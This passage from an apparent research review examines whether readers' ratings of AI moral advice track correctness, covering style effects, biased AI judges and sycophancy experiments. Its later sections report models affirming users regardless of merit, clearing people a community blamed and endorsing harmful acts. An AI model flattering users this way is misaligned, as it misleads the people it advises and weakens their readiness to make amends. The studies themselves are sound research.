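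Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of readers think it wrong to push the person off the bridge. If human answers split the same way, a randomly chosen reader will agree with a randomly chosen human answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the verdict is "wrong" in 95% of the AI's answers, the reader will agree with the AI 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), a gain of ten percentage points that comes only from the AI's answers being more uniform.

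The same arithmetic could explain some of the agreement that GPT-3.5-turbo received when Dillion and colleagues compared it with ordinary people. That agreement shows that the AI was correct more often only if the correct verdict is the one most of the community accepts.

In all three kinds of scenario, readers also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But nobody assigned these beliefs, so disliking an answer may also have led readers to conclude that an AI wrote it. The labelling experiment by Meincke and colleagues is better evidence of bias, because the researchers decided who saw the labels.

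### Newer models

All of these models are old by late 2026. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Garcia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 models, which are even older. They call their findings a snapshot of one generation of models and want researchers to repeat the tests on later ones.

Kilov and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by asking members of the public to choose between pairs of answers. On scenarios from published research, readers judged every model at least as good as the best of a group of laypeople at each of five reasoning tasks. On new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, readers judged three of the models worse than laypeople at picking out the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and the researchers estimated that it would win about 41% of its comparisons with the laypeople on that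 task.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included GPT-5 in a blind comparison on a neighbouring subject, self-discipline. Its participants were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, coaches and counsellors. They judged replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on the subject, and ranked both GPT-5 and GPT-4o above the reply that Reddit users had voted best. The older GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 did better on general benchmarks. If the same is true of moral advice, a more capable model won't necessarily earn higher ratings, and the results for GPT-4 are a poor guide to how readers would rate its successors.

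### What a "correct" rating records

None of these studies measured correctness independently of the readers. Aharoni and colleagues based their study on the comparative Moral Turing Test, which the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed in 2000. An AI passes if judges rate its moral answers as at least equal to a human's, so passing depends on the judges' opinions.

Dillion and colleagues came closest to the question by asking readers how correct the advice was. But a contested dilemma has no agreed answer to check advice against, so most readers will probably call advice correct if it recommends what they would have done. In the invented case from the previous section, a reader who thinks Nora should tell her brother about the will may well mark Answer A correct, including its false claim about his legal rights. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*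 quotes a similar warning about Dillion and colleagues' result from the researcher Maximilian Maier, who said that higher ratings don't mean the advice is "actually more sound".

Ratings of correctness may also reflect the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. If so, a high correctness score adds little information beyond the other scores.

Aharoni and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 for their ten questions, which is some evidence of how closely such scales move together. Alpha usually falls between 0 and 1, and it rises with both the correlations between questions and the number of questions. For ten questions of similar spread, 0.82 implies an average correlation of about 0.3 between any two. Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one quality therefore had only a moderate tendency to favour it on the others.

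A halo effect can't explain everything, since GPT-4 led by three pairs on intelligence and by none on compassion. Readers in Dillion and colleagues' study likewise rated GPT-4o more correct than Appiah but not significantly more nuanced, so they were evidently making some distinctions. A correlation between ratings doesn't prove a halo effect either, because thoughtful advice often deserves more trust. To test for one, a researcher would have to change one quality, such as the accuracy of a factual claim, and see whether the ratings of unrelated qualities changed too.

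### The case for taking the ratings seriously

The strongest evidence for trusting the ratings comes from Meincke and colleagues, because they did the most to remove obvious advantages of style. Readers rated GPT-4 at least as highly as Appiah, an experienced philosopher writing for publication, even when it imitated his style and wrote no more than he did. If readers had preferred GPT-4 only for its usual style or length, these controls should have removed its advantage and shown whether Appiah reasoned better.

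Readers also seem to have responded to what the advice said. Meincke and colleagues compared people who chose between a human expert and ChatGPT before seeing any advice with people who chose after reading both labelled answers. Reading the answers generally made people more willing to choose the AI, but it made them less willing on four dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. On these four, Appiah, the human expert, gave clear directions, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so the evidence is tentative.

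The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 seldom gave outrageous advice, since most readers would surely have objected if it had told letter-writers to defraud their relatives. If any advice within a reasonable range counts as correct, the ratings are also some evidence of correctness, because ordinary readers can probably recognise advice far outside that range. They are much less helpful for deciding which of two reasonable answers is sounder.

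The 57% preference for GPT-4 could occur whether its answers were usually sounder or usually less sound. Each row of this table is an invented case in which one answer to every dilemma is sounder than the other.

| Dilemmas where the AI's advice is sounder | How often readers choose the sounder advice | How often readers choose the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 57% |
| 60% | 85% | 57% |
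| None | 43% | 57% |

In the middle row, readers are perceptive and the AI gives the sounder answer somewhat more often than Appiah does. In the last row, the AI's answer is always less sound, but its prose slightly misleads readers. Results for each dilemma would help to identify the middle row, because readers would strongly favour the AI on some dilemmas and Appiah on others. The first and last rows would look identical on every dilemma, so telling them apart requires a standard of correctness.

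### Can many readers be right together?

A large number of unreliable judges can be reliable as a group. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose each reader has a 55% chance of picking the sounder of two answers, independently of the others. A majority of 101 readers will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 901 more than 99% of the time. By this argument, the casual judgements of crowd workers, which Gary Marcus distrusted, might together be more reliable than Appiah's.

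The theorem applies only when a question has a right answer and readers are trying to find it. The hardest dilemmas may not have one. Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and a reader could reasonably find a kind but evasive reply useful without thinking it sound. Dillion and colleagues asked about correctness, which fits the theorem better.

Each reader must also do better than chance. If each has a 45% chance of picking the sounder answer, a majority of 101 readers will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding readers will lower that figure. Readers probably beat chance when one answer is plainly callous or absurd, but they may not when choosing between two polished answers to a hard dilemma.

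In Kilov and colleagues' experiment with new scenarios, readers did not rate professional philosophers significantly above laypeople on any of the five tasks. The philosophers' answers may have been no better, since the researchers had picked the best lay answer to each scenario, or they may have been better without readers noticing. Because the ratings alone can't rule out the second explanation, they give some reason to doubt that readers recognize better moral answers.

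Some readers may not have read closely enough to do better than chance. The two answers in Meincke and colleagues' study together averaged about 670 words, which take more than two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The researchers discarded choices and ratings made in under 20 seconds, enough time to read about 80 words. In their first study, this removed 46 of the business students' 309 responses and none of the experts'. Many of the remaining readers no doubt took their time, but the cut-off did not exclude anyone who skimmed for 20 seconds or longer.

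The condition most likely to fail is independence. The readers worked alone, so they couldn't copy one another, but the theorem requires their errors to be independent as well. If a fluent sentence hides the same gap in an argument from everyone, a thousand readers will miss it together. For an average rating, the number of independent readers that *n* correlated readers are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

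where ρ is the correlation between any two readers' errors. If ρ is only 0.1, then 900 readers are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of extra readers can push the figure above ten.

The studies don't report ρ, which can't be calculated without knowing which ratings were errors. Kilov and colleagues did measure how often readers agreed. In the experiment with new scenarios, an average of 73% chose the more popular of two answers. Eight or nine people choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%, because small groups rarely split evenly. The readers therefore shared some basis for their choices, though a fairly weak one. It could have been an ability to recognize good reasoning or a preference for a certain style of prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues for the stylistic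 explanation.

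## How length, fluency, balance and confidence affect ratings

The stylistic explanation assumes that readers take shortcuts. To check a moral argument, a reader has to go back to the facts, look for people the answer has overlooked and test its reasons on other cases. Noticing that an answer is long, fluent or confident takes almost no effort, so a reader in a hurry may judge the argument by these features instead, often without realising it.

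People use such shortcuts because they often work. Those who know a subject usually have more to say about it, explain it more clearly and sound surer of themselves. People are also somewhat more likely to believe statements that are easy to read, a quality psychologists call *processing fluency*. This shortcut misleads readers when the fluency comes from something other than knowledge. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an early case, in which researchers asked ChatGPT in different wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Its arguments were well phrased but fairly shallow, and they supported the sacrifice in some answers and opposed it in others, so a reader who trusted good phrasing would have believed whichever answer came up.

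Style can also raise a rating by improving the reader's impression of the adviser. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people, who read moral dilemmas and imagined asking a language model for advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent and more likeable also thought it more moral. This fits the idea that clever-sounding answers make a model seem more moral, but the study did not vary how clever the answers sounded. Each respondent rated the model on all three traits, so the pattern could also have come from people who like AI rating it highly on everything.

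### Fluent and specialised language

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, published in Scientific Reports in November 2025, argues that style explains GPT-4's lead over the philosophy students. Liew and colleagues summarise its conclusion as follows: specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features (measurable properties of the wording) can predispose readers to see an AI as morally superior. Aharoni and Nahmias, two of the researchers who ran the original experiment, published a response in the same journal.

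After collecting the quality ratings, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants could tell which, so the passages differed noticeably. Style could explain the ratings only if there was such a difference, but in these ten pairs the reasoning differed along with the style. Style therefore remains a rival explanation, and measuring the wording more precisely would not confirm it or rule it out.

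Garcia and colleagues, who had many more answers to work with, found that readers tended to think a person had written an answer if it was short, contained typos or used first-person words like "I". All three features strongly predicted who readers thought the author was, with effects between *d* = 0.58 and *d* = 1.80. In the original answers, none of the three predicted whether readers agreed with an answer.

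The best evidence against a simple stylistic explanation comes from work on moral dilemmas by Garcia and colleagues, who conclude that surface features affect agreement through readers' guesses about the author, not because readers reward good writing directly. But those guesses could conceal a direct effect. Suppose, for illustration, that readers are 30 percentage points more likely to attribute a long answer to AI than a short one, and agree 10 points less often with answers they attribute to AI. Length would then lower agreement by 3 points (0.3 × 10). If length also directly raised agreement by 3 points, the two effects would cancel and length would seem not to matter. In a blind comparison where readers didn't suspect AI, only the favourable effect would remain.

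To test the effect of style, Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 shorten the answers of davinci-002, the older of their two models, and add typos based on human examples, until the answers matched the human ones in length and typos. They showed the results to 77 new participants, who agreed about equally with the human and AI answers in the personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. The AI had lost its advantage, which the researchers take as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

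The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Davinci-002's advantage in the personal dilemmas was not statistically significant even before the rewriting (*d* = 0.31). The significant result comes from comparing three sets of answers, one of which included answers from the newer davinci-003, so the change of model may account for some of the difference. GPT-3.5 could also have dropped a good reason while shortening an answer. In the rewritten set, use of the first person predicted agreement, which it had not done before.

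The words that best predicted whether readers agreed with an answer related more to its substance than to its style. Garcia and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many simple decision rules, to predict readers' responses from the words in each answer. "Lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. Answers that mention saving lives usually defend a sacrifice, and those that call it murder usually reject it, so these words mostly reflect the verdict and the reason for it. Participants were asked whether they agreed with a yes or no and its justification, which directed their attention to the substance. Style could have more influence when people are asked how thoughtful or trustworthy an answer is.

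### Length

A long answer looks thorough and gives readers more chances to find something they agree with. The most exact recent measurement of readers' preference for longer answers comes from health care. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five AI models scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria.

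For each extra standard deviation of length, the odds that a clinician gave a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each judge's figure to an answer that starts with a 50% chance of scoring above a cut-off, such as 3 out of 5.

| Judge | Rise in the odds of a higher score | Chance after one standard deviation of extra length |
|---|---|---|
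| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Human clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

A shift of five percentage points is small, but so were most of the AI's leads in blind comparisons of moral advice. The figures for some AI judges were much larger, which matters where developers use such judges in place of people.

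Williams and colleagues call the preference for length a bias, but they did not hold the content of the answers constant. A longer answer to a health worker may include the dose and the warning signs, and so deserve a higher score. The AI judges' scores suggest that usefulness does not fully explain the preference. Every AI judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, and the judges were not as lenient about missing information. Such a judge encourages padding because it may reward an extra sentence and seldom penalizes one.

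The same difficulty affects *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, which compares answers that Nigerian health workers wrote alone with answers produced with help from GPT. The assisted answers averaged about 120 words and the others about 75. Readers without clinical training found the assisted answers more trustworthy in 60% of 1,024 comparisons and more caring in 58%. These readers also more often found the assisted answers easier to understand, although a standard readability formula gave them a higher grade level (13.4 against 11.8). The mismatch could be a halo effect, or the longer explanations could be clearer in ways the formula ignores, since such formulas count only the lengths of words and sentences.

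Length appears to matter less in moral advice. GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah in the comparison by Meincke and colleagues, even though its answers were slightly shorter than his. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people's moral judgements moved towards ChatGPT's advice whether or not it came with an argument. The paper's explanation is that people find dilemmas burdensome and accept almost any advice as relief. If so, a bare verdict can influence people without the length that an argument adds. But people can follow advice they wouldn't rate highly, so this doesn't show that they would rate a one-line answer as highly as a full one.

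### Confidence

Listeners often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, because people who have checked their facts have reason to sound sure. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this shortcut with answers from language models, on tasks unrelated to morality. Several models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious, as if the author were unfamiliar with the topic.

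One group of paid crowd workers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Another group marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

Caution also made answers look less accurate than they were. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the crowd workers believed the cautious answers contained more.

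Hosking and colleagues changed more than confidence. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors. Models instructed to be cautious also refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally, and the researchers had to exclude the refusals. These differences make it risky to compare the quality scores of assertive and cautious answers, but they matter less for the main result, which compares the errors readers noticed with the errors in the same texts. The researchers knew what they were testing when they counted errors themselves, and they acknowledge that their counts were not strictly unbiased.

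Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. Readers may have rewarded confidence, or they may have perceived good answers as confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on many human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive than the gain in quality justifies.

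The same work comes close to testing for a halo effect, which the blind comparisons of moral advice do not do. The researchers showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different question, and told them to judge accuracy regardless of the question. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate than before. The workers still reported more factual errors in them, so the irrelevance of the answers had lowered the workers' opinion of their accuracy.

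The experiment applies most directly to the factual claims in moral advice. In Nora's dilemma about the will, Answer A wrongly asserts that her brother has a legal right to see it. Readers would presumably be more likely to miss the mistake in "Daniel has a legal right to see the will" than in "I think Daniel may have a right to see it". The models in the experiment are long out of date, but readers' tendency to trust confident wording has probably changed less.

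It is harder to say how confidence affects ratings of moral verdicts. A confident tone discourages readers from looking up the law on wills, but they can't look up whether Nora should keep her promise. That might make them rely on tone even more. It might equally make them rely on it less, because most adults have moral opinions of their own.

### Warmth

Warm language can suggest that an adviser means well, and formal language can suggest that the adviser is competent. In *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas for which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao recruited 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated, to talk to a specially built chatbot.

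Each participant first spent about six minutes discussing personal stress with the chatbot. The chatbot was warm with some participants, using expressions of care and emojis, and formal with others, concentrating on logic and efficiency. Participants then read a dilemma involving either a risk of death or some lesser harm, and the chatbot gave an answer the researchers had written in advance. The answer either accepted harm to one person to prevent a greater harm or refused to cause harm. Finally, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, its capacity to make moral choices and its capacity for moral emotions such as concern.

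Conversational style had little effect overall, but its effect depended on how serious the dilemma was. When the stakes were low, participants generally found the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended sacrificing one person to save more. Zhang interprets this to mean that people trust a chatbot whose manner suits the situation.

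Most people would rather not receive a life-and-death judgement from someone who has been sending them emojis. That preference can be reasonable, because a friend who chooses the wrong tone may well have misjudged the problem too. But the chatbot's tone came largely from a conversation about stress, which had no bearing on whether its answer to the dilemma was right. Participants also rated the chatbot rather than its advice, so the effect on ratings of correctness could be smaller.

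The experiment found no overall effect, but it could have missed a small one. If half of the participants saw each version of the chatbot, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. GPT-4's lead over Appiah on usefulness was only 0.08 standard deviations, so a preference for warmth strong enough to produce that lead could easily have gone undetected. The findings about severity depend on comparisons between groups about half as large, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on the details.

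### Hedging and balance

*Hedging* means qualifying a verdict, or withholding one, by stressing uncertainty or setting out several sides. It can be the most accurate part of an answer or a way to avoid answering. Suppose an adviser tells Nora, "It depends on whether your mother will speak to Daniel before he signs. If she will, leave it to her. If she won't, tell him yourself." This adviser is uncertain, but Nora learns what the decision depends on and what to do in either case. Another adviser tells her, "There are good arguments on both sides, and you need to find the path that feels right to you." This may sound just as balanced, but it gives her nothing new to help her decide.

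A third adviser might write, "You might want to consider telling Daniel." This adviser uses tentative wording but makes only one recommendation. Estimates of how often language models hedge differ greatly, largely because researchers have counted different things.

In the online requests for advice that *Recognition Without Authorization* examines, models relied on tentative words such as "might" and "could" however clear the situation was. The community's top-scoring replies leaned slightly towards plain assertions such as "you need to leave". On a post about splitting rent with a partner who earned more, the community's reply was simply to divide it in proportion to income. Even if each tentative sentence is harmless, constant tentativeness is a fault because readers can't use it to tell hard cases from easy ones.

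Models seem less likely to present an opposing view when the question has an accepted answer. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether people from each of 205 national and ethnic groups should have basic civil and political rights. They counted an answer as hedging if it mentioned an opposing view without firmly rejecting it, but not if it only described how well the law protects a right in practice. Among the six commercial models, the share of groups that received at least one hedged answer ranged from 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 28.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of answers that were hedged was much lower, because none of these models hedged on more than six of the 23 questions about any group. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most about 7.5%.

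No model hedged on slavery or torture. Hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections, and every model hedged more when the question began with "Given their history". In four of the seven models, the rate of hedging also depended significantly on which group the question was about. One model firmly supported the right of one people to return to their country, but gave arguments for and against the same right for another people. Unless a morally relevant difference explains it, this inconsistency is a defect that a researcher can identify without deciding how much hedging is ideal.

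Models asked to choose between two options rarely decline. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) described pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and asked which should receive the only available kidney. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it far more often than the models did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

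The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions that people had made about such cases. None of the models had abstained before training, but they often did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their abstentions were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to abstain in more than 75% of the cases where the person had abstained. The trained models therefore appeared appropriately cautious on average but often did not abstain in the right cases, and a reader who saw only a few answers would have no way to notice this.

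Models also tend to recommend an action when the facts are unclear. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines 72 answers about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model recommended an action that presupposed one reading of events, often after expressing uncertainty. Gemini did this in all 24 of its answers, GPT in 23 of 24 and Claude in 16 of 24. One user asked whether a friend who had not repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini wrote that it would "lean more toward" one explanation, then recommended a direct but gentle conversation to clear things up.

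That example is open to dispute, because talking to the friend is a good way to find out which explanation is true, and the model could recommend it without having settled on one. But a gentle conversation suits a forgetful friend better than an evasive friend. The count of 63 probably includes both answers that jumped to a conclusion and answers that gave sensible advice for someone who lacked the facts.

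On this evidence, the typical AI answer makes a definite recommendation in tentative wording. This may suit readers very well, because the adviser sounds modest but still tells them what to do. There is little direct evidence on how readers rate two-sided or non-committal moral answers, so it is uncertain whether they rate such answers more highly.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Readers in the study by Howe and colleagues found ChatGPT's advice more balanced than the columnists', but nobody varied the balance to measure its effect. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, reading the advice turned people away from GPT-4 on four dilemmas, all of them ones where Appiah gave clear directions and the model was more abstract. Votes on online advice may reflect a liking for plain assertions, but *Recognition Without Authorization* can't establish this because it compares top-scoring replies with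 AI advice rather than with low-scoring replies from the same community.

Outside moral advice, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other kind of error, including factual errors. Readers of moral advice may react the same way to an adviser who won't commit. If so, they would rightly give lower ratings to empty hedging, but they might also give lower ratings to an adviser who correctly tells Nora that the case is too close to call.

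### When style is partly substance

Length and balance often can't change without changing an answer's verdict or reasons, so they aren't purely matters of style. An answer that mentions Daniel's lender as well as Daniel, and explains why the lender's interests matter, will be longer than one that doesn't, and readers who prefer it may be responding to the extra reason. Balance may likewise be the right response when the considerations are balanced. Confidence also implies that the case is clear. If it isn't, "You must tell Daniel today" is misleading even if telling him is the best course.

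Not every correlation between style and ratings is evidence of bias. If a researcher statistically removed the effect of length from the ratings, this would also remove some of the credit that readers gave for good reasons. That credit may not have been deserved, though. A long answer may mention more relevant considerations, or it may repeat two of them in a reassuring way, and the correlation with length would look the same in both cases.

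To separate the effect of length from the effect of covering more considerations, a researcher could write four versions of the same advice, all reaching the same verdict. Two would mention only Nora's promise and Daniel's loan. The other two would add the lender's interests and the possibility that Nora's mother might change the will again. Each pair would have one version of about 100 words and one of about 200. The ratings in this table are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7.

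| | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Two considerations | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Four considerations | 4.2 | 4.7 |

In this example, doubling the length adds 0.5 points to the rating and doubling the number of considerations adds 0.2. A study that compared only the short answer with two considerations and the long answer with four would find a difference of 0.7 points, but couldn't separate the effect of length from that of the added considerations. Comparing all four answers could also show that extra considerations raise the rating more at 200 words than at 100, as would happen if readers gave credit for a consideration only when the adviser had room to explain it.

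Balance has to be tested differently because the right amount depends on the question. The researcher could pair a contested question, such as whether Nora should tell Daniel about the will, with a clear one, such as whether she should encourage the loan so that he will be too deep in debt to challenge the will. For each question, some readers would see an answer that commits to a verdict, and others would see one that presents two sides as equally strong. Readers who respond to substance should be more favourable to the balanced answer on the contested question than on the clear one, while readers who simply like a balanced tone would favour it on both.

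The same approach works for confidence. Readers who can tell when confidence is justified should reward it more on the clear question than on the contested one. If confidence raises ratings by the same amount on both, readers are probably responding to the tone.

These experiments still need judgements from people other than the readers. Before anyone collects ratings, experts would have to agree on which questions are contested and which considerations are relevant. Other people, who don't know the experiment's purpose, would have to check that the longer and shorter versions give the same reasons. The researcher would also need many dilemmas, since an effect found only in Nora's case might come from a single awkward sentence.

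The experiments would also have to be large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each reader rates one answer, a researcher would need about 900 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two versions. Testing whether that difference changes by 0.2 points from one kind of question to another would require about 1,800 readers for each of four versions, or 7,200 in all. Having each reader rate answers to several dilemmas would reduce that number considerably.

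## Experiments on advice that agrees with the user

People may also rate advice highly because it takes their side. *Sycophancy* is an adviser's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image regardless of their merits. Researchers can learn more about whether ratings track correctness from experiments on sycophancy than from experiments on length or tone, because they can reverse the verdict, keep the style much the same, and see which verdict people rate higher.

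Researchers first measured sycophancy in language models as agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader form that they call *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user literally said, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

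Suppose Nora keeps quiet about her mother's will, her brother Daniel signs for the loan, and she then asks an AI whether she behaved badly. The AI replies that she was right to honour her mother's wishes. That reply may be sycophantic or correct, and researchers can't tell which without something to compare it with, because sycophancy depends on what the AI would have said if she had behaved worse.

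### Measuring social sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues mainly compare models with people. Their measure is the *action endorsement rate*, which counts only replies that explicitly affirm or explicitly decline to affirm what the user did or plans to do:

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

The study tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven models that anyone can download. One set of questions contained 3,027 requests for advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered. The human answers had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests that the increase is 48 percentage points, to about 87%. If it is a relative increase, the models' rate was about 58%.

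This calculation excluded most of the models' replies. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies took an explicit position, and the rest were neutral or affirmed the user only by implication. An earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the models remained well above the humans when those replies were counted in various ways.

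Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as superimposing a former supervisor's signature on some work and submitting it. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the statements. Two research assistants checked a sample of 388 statements. One judged 85% of them harmful to affirm, and the other judged 97% harmful to affirm.

Researchers can also look for sycophancy without knowing who was right. In 2025, an overlapping group of researchers introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy that includes a test of whether a model sides with whoever tells the story. Suppose Nora asks whether it was acceptable to keep quiet, and her brother Daniel asks in a separate conversation whether she should have warned him. If the model tells Nora that she did nothing wrong and tells Daniel that she should have warned him, at least one of its answers is mistaken.

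This kind of test has limits. Nora and Daniel will each leave things out, so the model may be judging two different stories. In many quarrels neither person did anything wrong, so reassuring both is correct. A model can also pass by giving the same bad verdict to both.

### The community verdict in practice

The third set of questions came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users comment and vote. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the writer, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. In KUNC's *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (2026), a radio report, Cheng gives the example of someone who had left rubbish on the branches of a tree. The community blamed the writer, but models said, in effect, that this was reasonable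 because there were no bins.

The community's verdict has advantages as a standard. The voters had no stake in the dispute and voted before any of these models judged it. They also heard only the writer's version. People usually tell a story in their own favour, so a verdict against the writer is more credible than one for the writer.

The standard is also crude. The researchers took the verdict from each post's top comment, according to the preprint. That verdict doesn't show how divided the voters were, and a comment may rise to the top because it is funny or was posted early. The voters' norms may also be specific to Reddit. To check this, Cheng and colleagues used judgements from paid crowd workers instead, and their conclusions held.

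The 51% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it appears. For these posts, the researchers told the models to output only a verdict on whether the writer was at fault, so a model that chose at random would clear half of the writers. The models often failed to reproduce the community's blame, but this could result from carelessness as well as flattery. To separate the two, a researcher would also need to know how often the models blamed writers whom the community had cleared. A flattering model would rarely do so, while a careless one would do so about as often as it cleared writers the community had blamed. The comparison with human advice-givers is better evidence that models lean towards the user.

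### How people rate an adviser who takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from the forum, about extended family, household responsibilities, caring for children or social expectations. The community had blamed all four writers, but GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants did not know the community's verdict.

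Each participant read either an approving or a disapproving reply. The approving reply was GPT-4o's original answer. For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer in the same style, using the arguments from the human comment that blamed the writer. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, rated the reply's quality from 1 to 7, and answered questions about who was right and what they should do next.

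In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives that resembled one of four common types, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The researchers screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, most of whom presumably had no such conflict. The remaining participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done.

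This table shows how the approving reply or chatbot changed the average answers, compared with the disapproving one. Figures given in points use scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI advice (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) | +15% |
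| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) | +9% |

The measure of willingness to make amends combines three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The messages participants wrote showed the same pattern, with 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who got the approving one. Participants also trusted the approving adviser more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Based on these results, Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) calls sycophancy an urgent safety issue.

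In the live chat, participants rated the agreeing chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one's. That was a gain of about 9%, which implies that the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7. People evidently saw some merit in a chatbot that kept telling them they had behaved badly, so their ratings reflected much more than agreement.

The effect is still large compared with the differences in the blind comparisons. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4's lead over Appiah on usefulness was only 0.11 points. If approval adds 0.46 points, an adviser could gain that lead by siding with the letter-writer in 24 more letters out of every 100 (0.24 × 0.46 ≈ 0.11). Nobody has shown that GPT-4 did this, and quality is not quite the same as usefulness. Meincke and colleagues matched the answers for length and style, but that would not have removed such an advantage.

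Tone mattered much less than the verdict. In the experiment that varied tone, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. The friendlier tone did not significantly affect how participants rated the quality of the advice or whether they felt in the right, though it slightly changed how approval affected their moral trust in the AI. Labels affected quality ratings more than tone did. Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written them, but approval swayed their view of the dispute about as much whether the replies were labeled as human or AI.

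Participants did not seem to recognise the approving chatbot as biased. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that such remarks were about as common for the disapproving chatbot. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, yet participants rated them higher.

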